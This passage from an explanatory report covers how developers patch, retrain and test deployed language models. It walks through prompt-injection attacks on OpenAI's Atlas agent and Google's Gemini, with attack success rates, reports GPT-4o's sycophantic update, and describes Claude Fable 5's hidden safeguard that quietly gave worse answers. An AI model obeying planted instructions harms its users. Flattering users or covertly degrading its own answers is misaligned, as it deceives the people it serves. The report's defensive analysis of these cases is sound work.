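Arif and colleagues say that their prefixes can be added one after another, as software patches normally can, but their experiments mostly contradict this. They tried to add a gender bias patch to a Llama-2 model that already had a toxicity patch, and then a third patch that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

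They combined the patches in three ways. In stacking, they froze the first prefix, trained another on the patched model and used both together. In sequential training, they kept a single prefix and retrained it for each new problem. They also simply averaged the numbers of separately trained prefixes. When stacking two patches, and in the better sequential test, they mixed old toxicity examples into the later training to reduce forgetting. Without any patch, every prompt produced at least one toxic answer. With the toxicity patch alone, 43% did, an improvement of 57 percentage points. The last column gives the share of that improvement that survived:

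| Combination | Prompts with a toxic answer | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two problems, sequential | 58% | 74% |
| Two problems, stacked | 83% | 30% |
| Two problems, averaged | 100% | 0% |
| Three problems, sequential | 85% | 26% |
| Three problems, stacked | 93% | 12% |
| Three problems, averaged | 99% | 2% |

The newest patch usually worked well. After the third round, the model responded safely to 94% of harmful requests with sequential training and 100% with stacking. A company that tested only its latest patch would therefore miss that its earliest one had lost almost all its effect. Averaging failed on the newest problem too, with 8% safe responses compared with 10% without any patch.

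It might be safer to keep the examples from every earlier problem and train a new prefix on all of them each time, as Sangfor does with its filter. Each patch takes less than two hours, so this would be practical, but the paper does not test it. Separate prefixes for separate kinds of request might also work, but software would have to choose between them, and an attacker could try to make it choose the wrong one.

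Repeated repairs to the weights may last better. Gao and colleagues planted several backdoors in one model and reported them one at a time. Patcher removed each trigger as it was reported and kept accuracy high throughout. But every repair trained the model to refuse harmful requests despite a trigger, so the repairs were less likely to conflict than patches for toxicity, bias and refusal. For activation changes, Canesse and colleagues leave interference between many repairs to future research.

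### When the base model changes

Arif and colleagues showed that several reference models can supply the safe answers for one old model, but they still trained a new prefix for each old model. They describe the prefix as portable, which is a broader claim than their experiments support. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B both use 4,096 numbers per token, so a prefix made for one would fit the other. But its effect depends on the weights that process it, so there is little reason to expect the same effect in a model with different weights.

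Activation changes depend at least as much on the model. In the PatchBench experiments, the best strength for the refusal direction was 0.25 on Mistral-7B and 550 on Google's Gemma-3-4B. Using Mistral's setting on Gemma would barely affect the model, while using Gemma's on Mistral would probably ruin its answers. The direction also has to come from the model it is applied to.

A repair to the weights is lost when a company starts again from an older copy of the model or trains a successor. If the company reuses the poisoned data, the backdoor could also return. With any of these methods, engineers should rebuild the patch and repeat its tests when the base model changes, even if the old file still loads without an error.

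### Use by companies

Interest in activation changes extends beyond research. Anthropic planned to use steering vectors, which are directions like r, as a safeguard in Claude Fable 5. The three papers report laboratory experiments on open models, not patches to a commercial service. Several of Arif's co-authors work at IBM, but the paper does not report that IBM has given customers such a prefix.

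A company could use one of these methods without its users knowing. Users of a hosted chatbot see only its answers, and a refusal caused by a prefix may read exactly like one caused by ordinary training. Even if the company published the prefix, readers could not check it the way they checked Grok's system prompt, because it would be a list of 204,800 numbers.

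## Retraining the model against attacks: OpenAI's browser agent

In December 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of a model that customers were already using. The model was the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser OpenAI had launched two months earlier.

In agent mode, Atlas reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser. This exposes it to prompt injection, because anyone who writes text that the agent reads can try to give it instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The inbox contains an email with planted instructions, and the agent sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. Filtering the user's request would not help, because the request is harmless. The agent has to distinguish the user's instructions from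 anyone else's.

### The response loop

At launch, OpenAI said it had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns, according to Fortune (2025). The December post explains how the company also looks for attacks before anyone else uses them.

The search starts with a language model that OpenAI trained as an attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. The attacker sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and everything it did. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on an attack. OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from the public, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

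OpenAI then trains the agent against these attacks, focusing on the ones that currently work, so that it learns to ignore planted instructions and carry on with the user's task. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Engineers also study the successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the safety instructions the model reads. The December update included a new checkpoint, which OpenAI sent to all Atlas users, and stronger surrounding safeguards. When the company sees a real attack, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

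OpenAI published few measurements of this work. It reported that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. But OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, the time the fix took, or a false-positive rate. The false-positive rate matters because people sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in an email. For example, a patient might ask it to fill in whatever forms the doctor's office has requested, and an agent that had learned to ignore every instruction it reads would fail to do so.

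OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and thinks it is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts agreed the risk is inherent in the design. The new checkpoint is not reliable enough by itself, so OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow tasks, and check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email.

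### Google's training data for Gemini

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published much more detailed results for a similar method seven months earlier. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini as an assistant that could use email and a calendar. The attacker hid instructions in an email or a shared calendar event to try to make Gemini pass on private information, such as a passport number. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini correctly used the tool for sending the information out.

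In every setting, at least one of three automated attack methods produced an instruction that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of test cases. A highly successful instruction could cost less than $10 to make. The researchers left the public version's additional safeguards out of these tests.

They then prepared data for adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on attacks paired with the right responses. They generated realistic conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information, and inserted thousands of hidden instructions that had already fooled the model. To get a safe answer to each, they followed the malicious text with a warning telling Gemini not to expose private information. The researchers used a classifier to check the answers and kept those that did what the user wanted and ignored the planted instruction.

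The training examples paired the original conversation with the safe answer, so the model could learn to act as if the warning were there. Because a model, rather than human writers, wrote the answers, they stayed close to Gemini's usual style, which reduced the risk of damaging its other behaviour. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which did not need prepared answers.

Google used this data to develop a new model, Gemini 2.5, whereas OpenAI's Atlas checkpoint patched an existing one.

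### Attacks that adapt to the training

In the first test, the researchers tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used tools that were not in the fine-tuning data.

They then let the automated attackers work on Gemini 2.5 directly. Two methods, TAP and Actor Critic, write instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search assembles random-looking text. The email tool appeared in the fine-tuning data and the calendar tool did not. These are the success rates for stealing a passport number:

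| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, which is slightly more than half of the original rate and not "about 47%" as the paper puts it. Even after the retraining, the calendar attack still worked almost every time with TAP, and it took 2,160 queries to develop, half as many as against Gemini 2.0.

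The 18% and 94.6% come from different test sets, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of how much adaptation helps. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had stopped after the first test. OpenAI's loop should be less prone to this mistake, since it keeps training new versions of the agent against its best attacker. Without published success rates, outsiders can't tell how well the latest version resists attacks.

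The comparison between the two Gemini models also can't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 was more capable in general. The researchers think this probably helped the attacks written in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow malicious ones better. If so, the fine-tuning protected the model more than the table suggests. But the researchers used the same three attack methods to make the training data and to test the model, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often than any of them.

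In the hardest case, adding the warning to the prompt worked far better than retraining the model. With the warning, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0, which had not been retrained, in only 10.8% of calendar tests. Combining the warning with the retrained Gemini 2.5 reduced this to 6.2%. However, the warning can stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to. The researchers also suspect that it works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs just one action, than it would against a longer attack.

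Fine-tuning did not make Gemini noticeably less useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers, which matched other leading models. This is good evidence against broad damage but weaker evidence about agents, because people comparing chatbot answers rarely check whether a model still follows a legitimate instruction in an email.

### Atlas and its successors in 2026

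OpenAI added a cruder defence in June 2026. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes a setting that switches off live browsing, agent mode and deep research (a feature that compiles reports from many sources). An agent can't follow instructions on a web page it never opens, so this should protect users more reliably than training does, but they lose the features that make an agent useful. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had got around Lockdown Mode and reached a user's chat history, and that OpenAI had to patch it.

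By then OpenAI had decided to close Atlas after about ten months, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reports that the company is moving some of the agent's features to ChatGPT's desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser. Agents in those products will also read untrusted pages, so OpenAI needs to repeat its tests there. In August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* ("Trusted an AI agent with your daily routine?") that a hidden instruction had still got past the defences of Atlas and other AI browsers.

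### The stages of full retraining

OpenAI produced the Atlas checkpoint by further training an existing agent. Full retraining starts much earlier, with the data. Developers collect text, code, images and other material, and remove what they don't want the model to learn. In pre-training, the model learns to predict this material piece by piece, and acquires most of its knowledge and general ability. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant.

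Post-training turns the base model into a product. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the kinds of data this requires. Instruction data shows the model how to respond to requests. Reinforcement-learning data gives it tasks on which training can reward success. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, practised multi-step reasoning and mathematical proofs, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Human-preference data records which of several answers people preferred. Training a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions usually happens at this stage too.

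The company then has to test the finished model and fit filters to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, is more than 90 pages long. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control and resistance to jailbreaks, and includes tests by outside organisations. The company can also release the model in steps. Schenck (2026) reported on September 30, in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, that Google had first given Argon to a small group of testers working on cyber defence. Google opened the model to everyone on October 13.

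Repeating all these stages lets a company leave disputed material, such as song lyrics, out of the data from the start, which a patch can't do. The company can also change the model's abilities by choosing different data or a different design, while most patches only control when the model uses the abilities it already has.

A new round of training also lets developers repair many faults together. They can put examples of every known failure into one dataset and adjust the proportions if fixing one problem makes another worse. This is better than adding repairs one at a time, because separate repairs can cancel one another's effects, as the learned prefixes did. Developers can often do this in post-training, without a new base model.

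### The price of a new model

Full retraining is slow even for the largest companies. OpenAI told the Munich court that it would need at least six months. Google planned to release its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but had not done so by September 3, when Fortune published *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). If a jailbreak fix had depended on that release, the jailbreak would have stayed open all summer.

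Developers rarely publish their training costs. Willison quotes a CNBC report that Kimi K2 Thinking, a large Chinese model, cost $4.6 million to train, but the figure came from an unnamed source and CNBC could not verify it. Computing is also only part of the cost, since a new model needs new safety tests and rebuilt patches.

The new model will have faults of its own. In Google's automated tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash did better than Gemini 3.5 Flash on content safety but slightly worse on tone, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Google found this minor regression before release, but a fault that nobody has tested for is more dangerous. Waiting for a better model may not fix the original problem either. Shi and colleagues, who had been attacking successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, found that resistance to prompt injection did not improve along with general ability,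 and that some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack.

### Four models in seven weeks

Companies now release models much more often, which could make patches less necessary. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash, part of Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, came out only three weeks after the previous Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes the model as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for its design and training data. This strongly suggests that Google did new post-training on an existing base rather than repeating every stage of training. Google released four Flash models in 106 days while its larger flagship was late.

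The pace increased again in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It is unclear whether they share a base model. 凤凰网's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them as tuned differently for speed or for deeper research, which would fit a shared base. Neon also differed little from Carbon, scoring one point higher on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and costing about 17% less per task, which would fit a shared base too. But Google could also have trained several bases in parallel.

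Four releases in seven weeks means one about every 16 days. If a jailbreak report arrives at a random time, the next release is on average eight days away, which is within the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic expected to need to adjust its classifiers. But that release will probably come too soon to include a repair, because developers have to finish training before they can test. If they stop adding training data three weeks before each release, the first model with the repair arrives on average about 29 days after the report. That is much faster than six months, but still too slow for a dangerous jailbreak.

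A new release also protects only the people who use it. Constantin (2026) reported in *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app in November, about five weeks after Argon's general release. A business that has built a product on Argon may prefer to stay with it, because changing models means testing the product again. Google would then have to patch Argon too, or withdraw it.

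Releases may speed up further. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credits AI systems that help design, train and debug their successors for part of the lab's recent progress and faster release schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But only weeks earlier, Google's safety report on Argon had found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. If such help mainly shortens post-training, companies could repair refusals and resistance to prompt injection in a routine release, but they would still need a new base model to comply with a court order to remove songs from the weights.

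## Testing for regressions: the GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

A patch or a new model may fix one problem and cause another, which the company will find before release only if it tests for it. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented failure of release testing. OpenAI introduced the fault in training, and people ran into it in ordinary conversations, not through misuse.

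### Five days in April

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small post-training adjustments that engineers had often tested separately. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses a set of reward signals to rate the model's answers. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

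People often approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal and the other changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. Besides praising users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

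OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and that paying users were due to follow later on April 29.

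According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that might explain the flattery. Because he could not read the model's weights, comparing the prompts could reveal OpenAI's Sunday night edit but not the training fault that made it necessary.

### Good scores and vague doubts

OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. These covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and users seemed to like the update.

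Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines tell models not to be sycophantic and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave its quantitative results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

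The A/B test was particularly weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the faulty reward signal. A model trained to win approval should do well in a test that counts approval, so testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It will treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement.
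- It will add tests for sycophancy, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It will sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Willison (2025) found the first post thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Neither post includes test scores, so outsiders can't tell how much more sycophantic the model became.

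Anthropic had a similar failure a year later with a much smaller change. On April 16, 2026, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of tests had shown no regression. After users complained about quality, staff removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the new line on April 20. The line had reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, much as OpenAI's adjustments had looked beneficial one by one. Engineers therefore need to test the whole version they plan to release, as well as each change to it.

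### What to test after a safety patch

A test suite for a safety patch needs at least these parts:

| Test set | Doctor's note example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reported attack | The exact prompt about a play | The patch does not work |
| Unseen variants | A forged prescription for a museum display | The patch recognises only familiar wording |
| Every earlier patched attack | An old jailbreak that hid the request in a translation task | The new patch has weakened an old one |
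| Harmless near neighbours | A thank-you letter as a prop for a play | The patch blocks innocent requests |
| General ability and behaviour | Mathematics, coding, honest feedback on a poem | The patch has done broader damage |
| Other languages and product surfaces | The forged note in French, through the app, website and API | The patch has a gap |

The unseen variants should come from a different source than the training examples, as with any retrained filter. The near neighbours need particular care because general tests can miss damage close to the forbidden subject, as Canesse and colleagues found with activation changes.

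Engineers also need to test the version that customers use. In spring 2026, a bug made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use exactly the same version as customers.

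The suite should run after any change that could affect the answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important tasks and past failures, and rerunning it after changes to the model, the prompt templates or the way the software retrieves documents. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private data, but the answers need not match the old ones word for word.

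### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an attack still succeeds in a share p of attempts after a patch. If the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A developer who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. A claim to block over 99% of attacks, like the one Anthropic made for Fable 5's filter, needs at least this much testing.

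If one attempt succeeds, the number of attempts the developer needs to make the same claim rises to 473. If 20 attempts all fail, the developer can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 14%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of the attacks the patch will face. Running one prompt 300 times tests only that prompt. Running 300 paraphrases from one language model is better, but they may be so similar that they amount to far fewer independent attempts. No random sample represents an attacker who studies the patch to find its weakest point.

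Small increases in false positives take much more work to detect. Suppose the old filter blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and the new one blocks 0.2%. The number of requests to run through each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real increase of this size four times in five. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the answer is about 23,500 requests per version. On average the old filter would block 23 or 24 of them and the new one 47.

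Testing near neighbours takes fewer prompts than testing ordinary requests because a bad patch affects near neighbours more. If a patch raises their false positive rate from 2% to 10%, about 135 prompts per version are enough to detect the increase. A company in a hurry should therefore test a few hundred near neighbours first and the tens of thousands of ordinary requests later.

*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automatic test that used too few cases. Its software proposed changes to the safety instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and accepted a change only if unsafe behaviour did not rise on a test set. It accepted two changes and rejected five. The safety results came from only 90 cases, and one accepted change reduced the number of unsafe cases only from one to zero. The other had failed at first because a technical error had deleted a row, so the software compared one unsafe case in 89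 with one in 90 and counted the difference as an increase.

Such a strict rule is reasonable when rejecting a good change does little harm. It is less suitable for an emergency patch, where rejecting a good patch leaves a jailbreak open. Even a perfect score on 90 cases shows only that the unsafe rate is probably below 3.3%.

### Paired comparisons

Developers can use far fewer test requests if they give both versions of the model the same ones and compare the results for each request. If the versions agree on most requests, the difference between their scores varies much less from request to request than either version's score.

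Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions needed as

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' scores, and σ² is the variance of the difference between their results on the same question. In Kotawala's example, one model gets 65% right, the other 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. A paired test needs 1,028 questions, while an unpaired test needs about 1,470 per model. In 40 real comparisons from a public leaderboard, the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one. Kotawala warns that with three of five common calculators and formulas, an easy mistake in adjusting for pairing gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

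The saving can be larger for a filter. Suppose the new version blocks everything the old one did but blocks twice as many harmless requests, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The paired formula gives a sample size of about 7,800 requests instead of 23,500. On average, about eight of these would change from allowed to blocked.

McNemar's test, the usual test for such results, uses only the requests on which the two versions differ. If the patch had no overall effect, each of these requests should be equally likely to change for the better or for the worse. Six changes for the worse and none for the better, or the reverse, would then happen by chance about 3% of the time.

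### Right before, wrong after

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. An update can raise the average score and still cause many of them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the negative flips in updates to small open models. Between Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the score on 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points. But of the 1,245 questions the old model had answered correctly, the new one got 365 wrong, or 29.3%. The higher score implies that it also correctly answered about 428 questions the old model had missed. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, the old model correctly chose the blue whale, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

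The rate depends heavily on the task. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same update turned only 2.6% of the old correct answers into wrong ones. These updates also replaced entire models, so a small patch should usually cause fewer flips.

For a safety patch, a negative flip can be an attack that the old version blocked and the new one lets through, or a harmless request that worked before and now fails. Suppose a patch raises the number of attacks blocked from 90 in 100 to 92. It may have blocked two more attacks and let through no new ones, or it may have blocked seven more and let through five that the old version blocked. The second result is much worse, because people who know those five jailbreaks can use them again. Engineers should look at each flip and fix any that lets a serious attack through, even if the total has improved.

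Sheng and Lu also tried using the old model for the requests most likely to flip. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. In the three examples where they sent 10% of requests to the old model, overall accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points. The benefit was limited because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. This approach would be riskier for a safety patch, since the old model has the vulnerability the patch is meant to fix.

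### Random answers and repeated runs

A single refusal in a test is poor evidence that a prompt is safe, because a chatbot usually chooses among likely next words at random and may refuse a prompt once but answer it later. If a jailbreak prompt still works in 5% of attempts, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it, and ten runs have a 60% chance. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance below 5%.

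Single runs can also suggest changes that did not happen. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 questions ten times each on two versions of Meta's Llama and looked for changes too large to be random variation. He compared the results with a conventional test, which asks each question once and always takes the most likely word. The conventional test missed 42% of the questions on which performance had changed, and a quarter of the changes it reported were probably noise. Some of the disagreement may arise because the repeated runs chose words at random, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Cacioli found that three runs per question would usually have been enough for a reliable measurement. Three runs are adequate for comparing test scores, but too few for finding a rare jailbreak.

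*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from random variation in answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating questions reduces only prediction noise, so it does not replace collecting new ones. Prediction noise was usually the larger of the two in Wang's comparisons, so repetition helped a lot. On a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test with one answer per problem can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

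### Why a fixed suite goes stale

A fixed test suite lets developers compare versions over time, but it becomes less useful as they rely on it. They fix the failures it finds, sometimes by training on the same prompts or close copies, so a model may eventually pass because it has learned the test. Meanwhile, customers start using the product for new tasks, and attackers develop new methods. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted most of the attacks developed against its predecessor but did much worse against attacks designed for it.

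A test suite can also miss a regression because nobody thought to measure the relevant behavior. OpenAI said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main concern of its safety work. In September 2025, Anthropic had problems with bugs in the systems that run Claude. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only whether the final answer is right will not detect that a model is taking longer and making more errors along the way.

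Developers can keep a fixed core of tests for comparisons and add a second set that changes. The core should contain every earlier patched attack, and no one should train on the exact test prompts. The changing set should include recent attacks, new user complaints and prompts that nobody on the patching team has seen. After each incident, developers should add a test for the failure to the core, as OpenAI did for sycophancy.

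### Releasing an emergency patch in stages

If people are already using a dangerous jailbreak, the company may not have time to run the full test suite before it acts. It can start with the reported attack, a few hundred variants, the earlier patched attacks and the near neighbours. It can also run a new filter on live traffic, recording what the filter would block without blocking anything, and compare the results with the old filter's on the same traffic.

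The company then releases the patch to a small share of users and watches for changes in refusals, errors and complaints. If the service receives a million requests a day, collecting 23,500 requests takes more than two days at 1% of traffic but less than six hours at 10%. Software can return to the previous version automatically if a measure crosses a limit set in advance. The limit has to allow for random variation, or the software will keep undoing good patches. Engineers run the remaining tests while the patch spreads, and they reverse or correct the patch if the tests reveal a problem.

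The measures used during a limited release need to cover the relevant kind of harm. OpenAI's A/B test was already a limited release, but it mostly measured whether people liked the model. Staff should also read complaints and, where privacy rules allow, a sample of conversations. For any Claude Code change that might make the model less capable, Anthropic has promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before reaching more users.

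If a safety patch is released gradually, starting with 1% of users, the jailbreak still works for the other 99%, and an attacker who has the patch may get around it by opening another account. For severe cases, it is safer to give everyone a crude block at once and then introduce a more precise filter in stages. If the precise filter fails, the software should return to the crude block, because rolling back to the original version would reopen the jailbreak.

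### Detecting changes from outside

Customers and researchers often have to work out for themselves whether a company has changed a model. In an early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Unannounced changes are harder to detect, and running large tests every day is expensive. One project testing five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

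Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers average them over many requests. They then calculate how far the averages have moved:

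S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 or more for two older methods.

The researchers tracked 189 services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new version of the model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have been harmless. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, supplied.

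A later method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. A service that always chooses the most likely token will sometimes return one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one token appears. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider Together AI replaced one Mistral model with another.

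Customers who can't run such checks could share the work. *You've Changed* (2025) compares statistical features of longer texts from different dates and suggests that developers set up joint "observatories" to collect them.

All these methods are better at detecting changes to the model than changes to a filter. A new filter that blocks only suspicious requests will let the letter "x" through, and the reply will be unchanged. The fix to Fable 5 in June 2026 was this kind of change. To detect one, outsiders would have to collect harmless requests that a filter only just allows or only just blocks, and resend them regularly. If several changed from blocked to allowed on the same day, or the reverse, the company had probably retrained the filter or moved its threshold. Outsiders still would not know which jailbreak the company had meant to stop, or whether the change had worked.

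## Recording and disclosing patches: the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard, hidden from users, for requests about frontier AI development, such as help with building the systems that train large language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well by design, and nothing in the answer would reveal this. Outside tests for changes to a model would probably have missed the safeguard because it affected no other requests.

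Anthropic disclosed the policy in a short passage of the model's 319-page system card. It has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The original passage lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA. A company could use the same methods for an emergency patch.

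Anthropic built this safeguard as a precaution, not in response to misuse, so it was not a patch. In the revised card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers, whose systems could be as dangerous as its own but lack comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

### The reversal

Researchers began to protest within hours. By the next afternoon, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On June 11 the company announced that it would openly send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did with flagged cybersecurity and biology requests. It updated the system card the same day.

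According to the new card, Opus 4.8 answers in Anthropic's apps and the user sees a notice. In the API, the request fails by default, and the response includes a reason and a machine-readable category. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead. A researcher who sends thousands of requests can therefore count the affected ones and exclude them from the results.

The card's changelog records this change in the product's behaviour, which makes it more useful than OpenAI's log for GPT-6 Astra. However, the entry appears in the same list as spelling corrections and does not name the three methods that Anthropic originally planned to use.

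Some news reports misdescribed the safeguard. WinBuzzer, for example, called it a measure against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. But the original passage lists distillation separately, among the subjects that would trigger a visible fallback, and the announcement WinBuzzer quotes refers to "frontier LLM development". The mistake is harder to spot now because the revised card lists distillation and AI development together as subjects that trigger a visible fallback.

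### Arguments for and against hiding a safeguard

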